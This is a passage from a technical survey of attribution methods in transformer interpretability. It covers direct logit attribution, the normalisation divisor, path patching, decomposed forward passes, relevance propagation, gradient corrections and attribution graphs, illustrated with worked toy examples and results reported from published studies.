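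Each share equals the component's direct effect under zero-ablation with $\sigma$ held fixed, because subtracting the frozen run from the clean one cancels everything else. If the replacement is instead an output $r$ from another prompt, the share and the direct effect differ by $\langle d, r\rangle/\sigma$. McGrath and colleagues consider this term typically negligible if the other prompts are chosen so that the inserted output doesn't also push toward the original answer.

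The method needs only one run per prompt, so it is practical for large models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) used it on five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters to find which layers write a wrong plus or minus sign partway through a long calculation. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B computed every product in a determinant correctly but wrote a minus where it needed a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83. They replayed each solution up to the sign and calculated every MLP's share of the gap between the sign the model had written and the opposite sign.

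In Qwen, the MLP in layer 75 pushed toward a minus sign regardless of which sign the model wrote. The MLP in layer 77 pushed toward a plus, most strongly when the model wrote a plus. In Llama-3.3-70B, the MLP in layer 79 pushed toward whichever sign the model was about to write. These different roles show up as a difference in sign between shares from unaltered runs.

The shares didn't predict how easily an intervention could change the output. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream on integration problems. In Llama, this flipped 13 of the 14 held-out wrong minus signs. In Phi-4 it flipped almost nothing, although the decision appeared just as clearly in the late layers. About 15 layers in Phi-4 pushed toward the same sign, and the sign the model wrote led the other by a median of 17.8 logits.

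### What the fixed divisor leaves out

Holding $\sigma$ fixed makes the shares add up, but it ignores a component's effect on $\sigma$ itself. A stream with only two entries is enough to show this. Two components write (2, 0) and (1, 4), and the metric is the first entry after root-mean-square normalisation, without learned factors. The stream is (3, 4), so

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 4^2}{2}} = 3.536, \qquad m = \frac{3}{3.536} = 0.849$$

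The shares are 2/3.536 = 0.566 for the first component and 1/3.536 = 0.283 for the second.

Zeroing the first component leaves (1, 4). The divisor shrinks to 2.915, and the metric falls by 0.506 to 0.343. This drop is 0.060 smaller than the first component's own contribution, even though there is no later layer whose output could change. The difference arises because what the second component wrote is now divided by a smaller number.

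Zeroing the second component leaves (2, 0) and raises the metric from 0.849 to 1.414, even though the component's share is positive. The component writes in the metric's direction, but it also writes 4 in the other entry, which lengthens the stream and makes normalisation shrink everything more.

There are also ways to divide the metric exactly without fixing the divisor. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, applies the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax to the stream after each chosen layer, and credits the layer with the change in the right token's probability since the previous reading. The changes necessarily add up to the difference between the final probability and the probability at a stated baseline. The same idea works in the small example if an empty stream counts as a metric of zero, but the result depends on which component writes first:

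| Method | Credit to (2, 0) | Credit to (1, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the divisor fixed | 0.566 | 0.283 | 0.849 |
| Drop when zeroed alone | 0.506 | −0.566 | −0.060 |
| Successive readings, (2, 0) written first | 1.414 | −0.566 | 0.849 |
| Successive readings, (1, 4) written first | 0.506 | 0.343 | 0.849 |

Three of the four methods give shares that add up to the metric, so requiring the shares to add up isn't enough to settle how to divide it. With the divisor fixed, a component's share depends only on its own output and on one number common to all the components. The order in which the components write doesn't affect the shares. The heads within a transformer layer have no such order, although the layers do.

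Successive readings also depend on where the researcher takes them. In Nguyen's example from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, layer 12 is credited with 0.959 of the probability of the word "capital". Layer 12 is the lowest layer in the table, so this figure includes everything that earlier layers contributed beyond the baseline. Nguyen acknowledges that the method leaves out a layer's effects through the blocks above it, and argues that no method can give both total effects and an exact sum.

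A good compromise is to report both the share with the divisor fixed and the part due to normalisation, which keeps the interaction between them visible. The first component in the example has a share of 0.566 and a drop of 0.506, because the smaller divisor restores 0.060. The second has a share of 0.283 and a drop of −0.566, so the part due to normalisation is 0.849.

A real component is usually a small part of the stream, but removing it changes the divisor, which rescales the many other components. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the share of each head in GPT-2 small with the effect of subtracting that head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49 percent of the typical effect. Their metric was the logit of the correct token,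 which rescaling distorts more than it distorts the difference between two logits.

Baroni and colleagues also removed the problem by replacing the divisor in GPT-2's normalisation layers with a fixed average. They did this one layer at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adjust. In the resulting GPT-2 small, shares and recomputed effects agree exactly. Its loss on web text is 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. The exact shares describe the new model, and the researchers caution that its internals are only similar to those of the original.

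### Path patching

Path patching measures a component's direct effect by intervening. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the heads that write directly to the output in the IOI task. They ran GPT-2 small on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and stored every head's output from both runs. They then reran the original sentence with one head set to its output from the copy and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Any change in the gap therefore came from that head without passing through another head.

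Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, the name movers, raised the gap, and two others lowered it. The same procedure can measure a head's effect on another head instead of on the output, so it is useful for tracing indirect routes.

The MLPs and the normalisation recompute in this version of path patching, so its results can differ a lot from direct logit attribution. Suppose A writes 4 and B responds by writing −3. Path patching with zeros credits A with 4 if B is an attention head, which stays frozen, but with only 1 if B is an MLP, which recomputes. To reproduce the share from direct logit attribution, a researcher has to insert zeros and also freeze the MLPs and the normalisation divisor.

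Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes through a network. Their example has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output. Giving each occurrence its own label separates the routes:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

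Changing $x_1$ alone alters what $f_0$ writes to the output while $f_1$ still reads the original value, which gives the direct effect of $f_0$. Changing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together also changes what $f_1$ reads, which gives the total effect. Changing only $x_3$ gives the effect of $f_0$ through $f_1$.

A component A may affect the output only through another component B, or it may write to the output directly while B reads A's output and amplifies or cancels the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that these two cases look the same if the researcher replaces A's output everywhere, as ordinary ablation does. Patching only the direct route from A to the output distinguishes them, because it has an effect only in the second case.

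*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses path patching for much the same reason. The task is to complete a span of years with a year later than the first. If the model's answers change when the researchers change only the route from an MLP to the logits, a reaction by later components can't be the cause. The researchers replaced components' outputs with those from prompts in which the first year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after, say, 32 then favours years after 01, which increases the model's error. The score also includes the harm done by substituting a false year, so it differs from the component's contribution measured from zero.

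### What freezing costs

A frozen run combines values that may never occur together in normal use. In the counterweight model, for example, B writes −3 only when A writes 4, so A at zero with B frozen at −3 could never occur outside such a run.

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they try to separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through something else. Suppose a drug acts on the heart both directly and by lowering blood pressure. To isolate the direct effect, they would need to know how a patient does on the drug with the blood pressure the patient would have had without it. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives conditions under which data can reveal the average of this effect, which it calls the natural direct effect, and notes that data can't reveal it in general. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022)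 explains that nobody can observe both the treated outcome and the untreated intermediate value (here, blood pressure) in the same individual, because they come from conflicting interventions.

An interpretability researcher is in a better position because they can run the same network twice on the same prompt and splice the runs together. This makes the direct effect easy to compute, but it still describes a hypothetical combination of the two runs.

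How much this matters depends on which components are recomputed. If the researcher freezes all later components and the divisor, nothing nonlinear reads the altered stream, so the result is just a subtraction. If the MLPs are recomputed, as in the original path patching, they receive a mixture of one head's new output and the other heads' old ones, and may produce outputs that they never would in an ordinary run.

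*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, includes a check for such cases. It records each component's activations in ordinary runs and fits a normal distribution to them. When a researcher patches in an activation $a$, it computes the distance from the mean $\mu$, scaled by the covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

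By default, the library flags activations with $D$ above 2, and treats a flagged activation as a possible false lead if patching it produces at least a tenth of the effect under study. The check is sensible, but its threshold is much too low for a long vector. If a component's 768 entries followed a normal distribution, a typical activation from an ordinary run would have a $D$ of about 28. The threshold has to grow with the number of entries, or be set from the distances measured on new activations from ordinary runs. The check also tests the patched activation on its own, so it can miss a mixture of outputs that are each ordinary but never occur together.

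### Components that act through others

A component can be essential to a behaviour and still have a share of zero, as GPT-2 small's duplicate token heads do. This can also happen when the component writes at the last position. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes heads whose output points toward the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. Direct logit attribution cannot find these heads, nor can any other linear reading of the residual stream before that MLP.

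A component that affects the metric only through later components correctly gets a direct share of zero, but that is no reason to discard it. McGrath and colleagues point out that every change in the logits eventually arrives through some component's direct effect, so the direct shares are a natural starting point for methods that follow indirect routes. These methods pass part of each last writer's credit back to the components it reads.

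### Outputs far from the end

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that direct logit attribution is less interpretable in early layers because it leaves out what later layers do. Many later components read an early component's output. That output may contain a signal about grammar or position that happens to overlap with the direction $d$, so a nonzero share may reveal little about the output's function.

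One common response is to learn a linear map from an early layer's stream to the final one and read the component's output through that map. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* suggests that a learned map could in principle correct for rescaling and for later heads that amplify or cancel the output, though not for the nonlinear computation in MLPs. But such a map includes the typical effects of the later layers, so the reading shows what usually becomes of such an output and credits the early component with work that later components do. This is useful for interpreting an early output, but it doesn't measure the component's own share.

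With the plain method, the shares of early-layer components count toward the total, but a high rank among them is weak evidence that a component plays a role in the task, as the first-layer results of Chen and colleagues showed. A large share is a reason to look at what later layers do with the component's output.

### Writes that a later layer always cancels

The most serious objection to direct logit attribution is that it gives a component full credit for what it writes even if a later layer removes nearly all of it. This isn't unusual, because neighbouring layers often partly cancel each other's outputs.

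Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an extreme case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remained in the stream $a$ at each later point:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

For head 2 in the first layer, this ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where it dropped almost to zero. Six of the eight attention heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of head 2's output. When the researchers subtracted that output from what those six heads copied, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the heads were responding to head 2's output rather than opposing it by chance.

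The cancellation carried over to the logits. Janiak and colleagues measured how much the first head and the erasing heads each contributed to the logit gap between the model's top two predictions, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on the first head. On average, the erasing heads canceled about 61 percent of the contribution credited to the first head.

They then wrote prompts on which the first head would look important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Direct logit attribution gave the head substantial credit for this difference. But when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, its share of the credit barely changed. The shares of the other heads that scored highest on these prompts changed a great deal under the same test.

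Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The experiment shows something slightly narrower, that the head pushes toward "bottom" regardless of the text. A constant push is still a contribution relative to zero, and whether it affects the output depends on how much of it the later heads remove. Relative to its average output, the head contributes almost nothing on this prompt. Stating the reference point therefore solves much of the problem in this example, but it wouldn't help with a head whose output varied with the prompt and was then erased every time.

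The remedy in that case is to read the components' shares together. Direct logit attribution captures the cancellation, because the erasing heads have negative shares and the total is right. The error comes from ranking components by share and looking only at the top of the list. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers and measuring total effects by patching. If a component has a large share but a small total effect, its contribution may be cancelled, although a backup or the normalisation could produce the same pattern.

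A researcher who wants one number can report the net contribution of the writer and its erasers as a single unit. The unit should include only the part of each erasing head's output that erases the writer's, since the head may also have other functions. Janiak and colleagues isolate this part by computing each erasing head's output twice, once normally and once with the writer's output removed from what the head copies, and taking the difference.

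## Carrying credit back through later components

A relay is the simplest case of a component that acts only through a later one. Component A writes 2 units along a hidden direction orthogonal to $d$. Component B reads that direction and writes three times that amount, 6 units, toward the right answer. The rest of the network adds 1 unit, so the metric is 7.

A's own share is 0 and B's is 6. But zeroing A removes the input B needs, so it lowers the metric by 6, just as zeroing B does. With the 1 for the rest, the drops total 13, although there are only 7 units to explain.

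Whether A or B counts as the source depends on where in the network credit is measured. Just before B runs, the residual stream contains A's output and the output of the rest. A's output gets a credit of 6 there because of what B will do with it. Just after B runs, A's output gets 0 and B's gets 6. The credits total 7 at either point, but adding A's 6 from the first point to B's 6 from the second counts the same contribution twice. A researcher who carries credit back therefore has to record the credits separately for each point or report the whole route from A through B to the metric as a single item with a credit of 6.

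The same calculation works for the two small models of compensation. In the counterweight model, A's output receives a credit of 4 when measured after B has run and 1 when measured before, because B cancels three quarters of it. In the model with a switching backup, B is off in the clean run and passes back no credit, so A's output receives 4 at both points. Carried-back credit thus includes every reaction that occurred in the clean run and excludes those that only an ablation would trigger.

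### When two signals multiply

Passing credit back is easy when B only scales its input, but transformers also multiply signals together. An attention head multiplies the values it reads by attention weights, and the MLPs in most recent models multiply a content signal by a gate. Suppose B multiplies A's 2 by a control signal of 3 from another component, G. B still writes 6, but it is no longer obvious how much of the 6 to credit to A.

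| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero each in turn | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Multiply each output by the metric's gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Hold G's signal fixed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Give half to each factor | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Two of these rules account for B's 6 exactly but assign different credit to G, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. Holding the control signal fixed measures what content reached the output, given the model's routing. Halving also gives credit for the routing, in a proportion set by convention. Most of the differences between the methods below come from this choice.

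### Splitting the stream and running it forward

The most literal way to follow a component's output is to keep it separate from everything else while the rest of the network runs. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do this with what they call a decomposed forward pass:

1. Split the residual stream at some layer into pieces that add up to it, for example one piece per attention head in that layer and one for everything earlier.
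2. At each normalisation, divide every piece by the divisor from the clean run.
3. At each attention layer, move every piece between positions with the clean attention weights. With the weights fixed, the remaining operations are linear, so each piece passes through on its own.
4. At each MLP, keep every neuron's clean activation and divide what the neuron writes among the pieces.
5. At the end, project each piece onto the output direction.

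The pieces add up to the clean stream at every layer, and their final projections add up to the logit. The fourth step needs a rule, because a neuron's nonlinear response doesn't divide naturally. If piece $p$ contributes $a_p$ to the neuron's input, Hong and colleagues give it the share

$$\alpha_p = \frac{e^{a_p}}{\sum_q e^{a_q}}$$

This keeps the sum exact, but it can give credit to the wrong pieces. Suppose B in the relay is a single neuron, and A's piece contributes 2 to its input while the rest contributes 0. A's share is then 0.88 and the share of the rest is 0.12, so the rest receives 0.72 of B's 6 units even though B did not respond to it. With a hundred such idle pieces instead of one, A's credit falls to 0.41 units. A piece that pushed against the neuron's firing would still get a positive share. Checking the sum can't reveal these errors because the total is right in every case.

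The method nevertheless did well in a practical test. Hong and colleagues gave models factual questions along with false information, and trained a linear classifier to detect an "untruthful" direction in the stream. They then traced which prompt tokens had moved the stream in that direction, and masked those tokens. Llama-2-7B-chat answered 57.5 percent of one set of questions correctly without the false information and 10.2 percent with it. Masking the traced tokens raised accuracy to 43.1 percent. An earlier method, which masks tokens whose own activations look untruthful, raised it to 25.7 percent. On multiple-choice questions, the earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models tested, by 8.2 and 3.6 percentage points.

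The amount of computation grows with the number of pieces, since each one has to pass through the remaining layers. Treating every neuron in a modern MLP as a separate piece produces thousands of them, which have to be run in batches.

### Sending the target backward

Jantsch and colleagues avoid this cost by reversing the direction. Their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, starts from the output direction and works out, layer by layer, which direction in the earlier stream would have the same effect on the logit. They call the result the effective target. In the relay, the target after B has run is $d$. Taking it back through B adds three times the hidden direction $h$:

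$$t = d + 3h$$

A's output is $2h$, and its dot product with $t$ is 6, which is its worth just before B runs. Once the effective target at a given depth is known, one dot product gives the credit of any component that writes there, whether it affects the metric directly or through later components. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the credit of every component in the network.

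Jantsch and colleagues divide the credit for a product between content and control. For a gated neuron, they compute one version of the target with the gate frozen and another with the content frozen, then average the two. In the second version, they carry the target back through the gate's nonlinear function by replacing that function with the straight line from the origin to its actual value. For an attention head, half of the credit goes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. In the example with A and G, dividing the credit equally gives 3 to each.

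On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a set of reading-comprehension questions, the method took 129 seconds. DePass took 5,452 seconds, and activation patching, which replaces one component's output at a time and reruns the network, took 5,371. Peak memory was similar for all three. Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores for the model's 1,024 attention heads with the effects that activation patching measured on 200 IOI prompts. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 of them had negligible effects, so their order was close to arbitrary.

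The credits don't add up exactly to the target logit, because the method passes them through the softmax using a first-order approximation whose constant term absorbs part of the credit. Jantsch and colleagues put this loss at about 2.3 percent per layer. By the time the credit reaches the input, the normalised gap between the total and the target logit is 0.73. If the gap is relative to the logit, as the name of the measure suggests, nearly three quarters of the logit is missing. That is better than the 1.01 they report for multiplying each input by its gradient, but a gap this large makes the scores more useful as a ranking than as an account of where the logit came from.

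The even division between content and control is also a compromise. When Jantsch and colleagues varied it, their scores for prompt tokens were most accurate with 50 to 70 percent of the credit going to content, compared with only about 20 percent for heads and neurons. The best division apparently depends on what one is scoring, which makes it harder to argue that a single rule describes how the model works.

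They trace the logit of one token, so they miss any component that helps only by lowering a rival token's logit. Tracing the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits instead would also capture components that lower the "John" logit.

### Following the choice of where to attend

Unpack, the method of Chen and colleagues, also works backward from a single forward pass, but at each step it divides credit among named components instead of carrying back one direction. It starts with the direct shares at the last position. If a name mover has a large share, Unpack first divides that share among the positions the head read, according to how much each position's value, multiplied by its attention weight, pushed toward the answer. It then divides each position's part among the earlier components that caused the head to attend there.

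This second division is possible because of how a head computes its attention scores. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of a query, computed from the stream where the head writes, and a key, computed from the stream where it reads. If $x_q$ is the query position's stream and $c_k$ is what component $k$ wrote at the other position, then

$$\langle W_Q x_q,\ W_K \textstyle\sum_k c_k\rangle = \sum_k \langle W_Q x_q,\ W_K c_k\rangle$$

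so with the query held fixed, the score is an exact sum over the components that contributed to the key. The same applies to the query with the key held fixed, and the values are also linear in the stream. In the full version of the method, keys, queries and values each receive a third of the credit. For an MLP, Unpack divides the credit among neurons and then among the components that contributed to each neuron's input. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the token embeddings.

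Dividing credit in proportion to contributions becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4 to a score of 1, the first receives five times the available credit and the second receives minus four times. Chen and colleagues put a soft lower limit on the divisor to prevent such extreme values, but as a result the credits no longer add up exactly to the available credit.

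On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the correct name received the most credit of any token 97 percent of the time. When the method followed only the keys, this fell to 21 percent. The best-performing version also divides credit according to how closely each value aligns with the head's output. This matters because attention heads often place much of their weight on the first token, whose value contributes almost nothing. In the name-mover heads, the alignment was 0.08 for the first token and 0.93 for the correct name.

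The model copies the right name in this task, so it is not surprising that this name gets the credit. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the wrong name, "John", which occurs twice. When they traced the logit gap in favour of "John", its first mention received 22.2 percent of the positive credit and its second only 7.3 percent. In matched prompts without a repeated name, a name in the second position received 23.9 percent when it was the one being traced. The credit therefore reflects that the repetition, which the model detects at the second mention, works against "John".

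Unpack can also start from a component instead of the output, which is how it finds the duplicate token heads, whose direct effect is zero. Wang and colleagues had described a chain in which these heads feed a set of intermediate heads, which shift the name movers away from "John" by changing their queries. Starting from the name movers, Chen and colleagues found the intermediate heads among the strongest contributors to the queries on every prompt, with a median rank of 1. Starting from the intermediate heads, they found duplicate token heads in the value input 95 percent of the time, again with a median rank of 1. In each case they looked only at the input named in the published circuit. When they ranked by all inputs together, the median ranks were 4 and 2, still high enough to find the heads without knowing the circuit in advance. These rankings left out the MLPs and the first-layer heads,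 which tend to receive credit just because many paths pass through them.

The method needs no interventions, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of layers. The largest model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues expect to need shortcuts above about 10 billion. They tested the method only on IOI, whose circuit was already known.

### Relevance propagation and a dispute about its rules

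Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older family of methods on the same principle. The output starts with all the credit, called relevance, and each unit hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors and uses a first-order approximation to pass relevance through the softmax. An earlier version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. Both methods need one forward and one backward pass.

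*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to AttnLRP. One is that halving relevance at each multiplication can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 receives half of the relevance, 12, and the other two receive 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each.

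AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its matrices, even when the function it computes stays the same. Researchers confirmed this with two small attention networks that classified images of digits, had no softmax, and differed only in that order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, whereas a method that depends only on the function would have given 1. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped for the same test.

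This objection is weaker than it looks for someone interested in components, because heads and MLPs are themselves features of the implementation. Two networks that compute the same function with different heads should get different explanations, since the question is which head did what. The objection applies only to the order of multiplication, which is a poor reason to give one of three equal factors twice the credit of each of the others.

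The other objection, from You and colleagues, is that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. They compared each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in the output when one token is removed. In a BERT model classifying the sentiment of short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. Most of the improvement came from freezing attention in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, however, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

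The softmax rule does have a defect, and it is worse than You and colleagues suggest when they describe the rules as conserving relevance at each step. For scores $Z_i$ and attention weights $A_i$, the rule is

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

If all the scores are equal, these terms add up to zero, however much relevance came in. Jantsch and colleagues use a version of the rule, and their credits fall short because of the same loss.

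It is much less clear whether freezing attention is the better alternative, because leave-one-out is itself an ablation. It underrates any token whose information is also available elsewhere, and it can overcount: in the three-factor example, it gives each factor 24, a total of 72 for an output of 24. A comparison by Edin and colleagues favors AttnLRP instead. They removed tokens cumulatively, starting with those that a method ranked highest, so that other copies of the same information would eventually be removed too. On a fact-checking dataset, AttnLRP beat frozen attention in all five Llama and Qwen models on which they ran both. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest lowered the output by 65 percent on average, against 21 percent for frozen attention. The BERT results may therefore reflect the use of single-token removal more than the softmax rule.

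### Gradients and their repairs

Attribution patching is the cheapest way to estimate total effects. It replaces the ablation with a linear prediction of what the ablation would do:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_c(r) = \Big\langle o_c - r,\ \frac{\partial m}{\partial o_c}\Big\rangle$$

Here $r$ is the replacement value, which is zero for a zero-ablation. The backward pass gives the gradient for every component at once, so a researcher needs one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if the replacement comes from a different prompt.

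In the relay, the estimate for A is exactly 6. In the counterweight model it is 1, which is correct. In the model with a switching backup it is 4, because an infinitesimal change to A doesn't switch B on, although actually ablating A has no effect. The estimate is therefore wrong as a prediction of the ablation, but it is the better measure of what A did in the clean run. Gradients can thus, by accident, be unaffected by a backup that switches on only under ablation, while still being affected by a component that always opposes A.

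Gradient-based estimates fail more seriously where small changes barely affect the network's output but large ones do. Suppose an attention head gives two positions scores of 10 and 0, and their values are 1 and 0. The first position gets nearly all the attention weight, so the output is almost 1. Lowering its score to 0 would halve the output. But the gradient at a score of 10 is only 0.000045, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.00045, and a component that supplied this score would appear to have almost no effect.

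AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' method, corrects this by recomputing the softmax with the changed queries or keys and using gradients only for the computation after it. To handle cases where a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, it also repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. If B cancelled everything A wrote, the ordinary gradient would give A a score of zero, but blocking the gradient through B would reveal A's contribution. Because the method takes absolute values, the scores no longer add up to the metric, so they are used to find candidates for exact testing.

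Edin and colleagues make three changes to the backward pass, and each addresses a specific distortion:

- They treat the normalisation divisor as a constant, so that rescaling doesn't offset a component's effect.
- They divide the gradient by two wherever two signals multiply: attention weights and values, queries and keys, and the two branches of a gated MLP. Without this, both factors receive the full credit, as the table for A and G showed.
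- They compute the softmax's gradient as if the attention weights were more evenly spread, because an attention score can have a gradient near zero when several positions supply the same information.

The last change helps when, for example, three positions have attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The first value is only 0.02 above the weighted average, so the gradient for its score is small. Edin and colleagues recompute the weights at a temperature of 2, which spreads them to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. This increases the distance to 0.09 and makes the gradient larger. They leave the forward pass unchanged.

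The score is the average relative fall in the output as the highest-ranked tokens are removed cumulatively. For Llama-3.2 1B on the fact-checking dataset, multiplying inputs by ordinary gradients scored 0.39. Halving at products alone scored 0.40, halving with a fixed divisor scored 0.60, and all three changes scored 0.62. The changes worked much better together than singly, and most of the gain here came from pairing the first two. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the three changes together raised the score from 0.18 to 0.69.

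The softmax change was less reliable. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, it lowered the score on the fact-checking data from 0.62 to 0.51. Edin and colleagues noticed that this model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models' gradients, but they couldn't establish that this was the cause. They also acknowledged that raising the temperature alters the gradient in several ways, so the improvement elsewhere may not come from correcting for redistributed attention.

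These scores are for prompt tokens. For components inside Llama-3.2 1B, the modified gradients did clearly better in early layers than attribution patching and the softmax correction of AtP*. In middle and late layers, integrated gradients did slightly better. That method takes more compute and averages gradients along a path between the replacement and the actual value. It makes sense that the changes help most in early layers, where the gradient passes through the most products and normalisations.

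### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with the nonlinearity of MLPs by replacing them with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. The transcoder has a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the word before this was a first name". Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

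For a given prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their clean values. They also add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs'. With everything else fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. These contributions form the edges of an attribution graph. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a unit of it adds $w_{s\to t}$ to the input of feature $t$, the edge between them is

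$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The graph avoids the double count in the relay because it keeps the stages separate. It would have an edge from A to B and another from B to the output, but none directly from A to the output.

The researchers tested such routes by intervening on the original model. Given the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95. The graph for this sum shows one route that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the later features on the last-digit route weakened and the model answered 98. The estimate of the size remained, and the tens digit was still correct.

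The edges into each feature add up exactly, but only because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model produced the same next token as the original model on half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues report that in one representative graph, features rather than errors accounted for 80 percent of the inputs, weighted by importance. Only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because every route that reaches an error term stops there.

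The graphs predict interventions fairly well over short distances. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the transcoder version and the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, as expected, because a model with frozen attention and normalisation can't reproduce the compensation in the real one.

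Most of the effort goes into training the transcoder, which a researcher has to repeat for every model. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 30 million features. The transcoder can also obscure component boundaries, because a feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of real components. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven features, each passing the signal to the next, and the cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but it no longer shows which MLP was responsible.

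### What frozen attention hides

DePass, CP-LRP and attribution graphs all hold attention weights fixed, so they can show what a head moved from one position to another but not why it attended to that position. This matters for behaviours that depend on the choice of position. In IOI, for example, the intermediate heads influence the answer mainly by changing which positions the name movers attend to. With attention weights fixed, neither the intermediate heads nor the duplicate token heads that feed them get credit for this effect, just as G gets 0 in the earlier example.

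Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* how this limited their own graphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph had a strong edge directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output. That edge is accurate but explains very little, because it doesn't show how the model came to attend to "Sally" instead of any other word.

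Their remedy uses the same property of attention scores as Unpack. They write the stream at both positions as a sum of features and multiply out the dot product, which turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For the heads that copied "Sally", the important pairs showed a general tendency to attend to names and a more specific one to attend to names of aunts and uncles.

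To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where it entered the attention scores of the relevant heads, leaving the content those heads would copy intact. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on between 3 and 10 percent of all heads, and they suspect that other heads began attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many. So compensation can also affect experiments that change where a head attends without removing its output.

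The method revealed a similar mechanism in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The earlier graph again had only a direct edge, from the letter "B" in the options to the answer "B". The attention scores showed that the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the text of that option. Suppressing the feature there and adding it to another option changed the answer.

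An attention weight depends on the scores of all positions, so explaining one score does not fully explain the weight. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the rest. The method also computes those other scores, but a researcher has to look through them by hand. For this work, Kamath and colleagues also had to replace the transcoders with features of the residual stream at each layer, so credit passing through the MLPs is no longer exactly linear.

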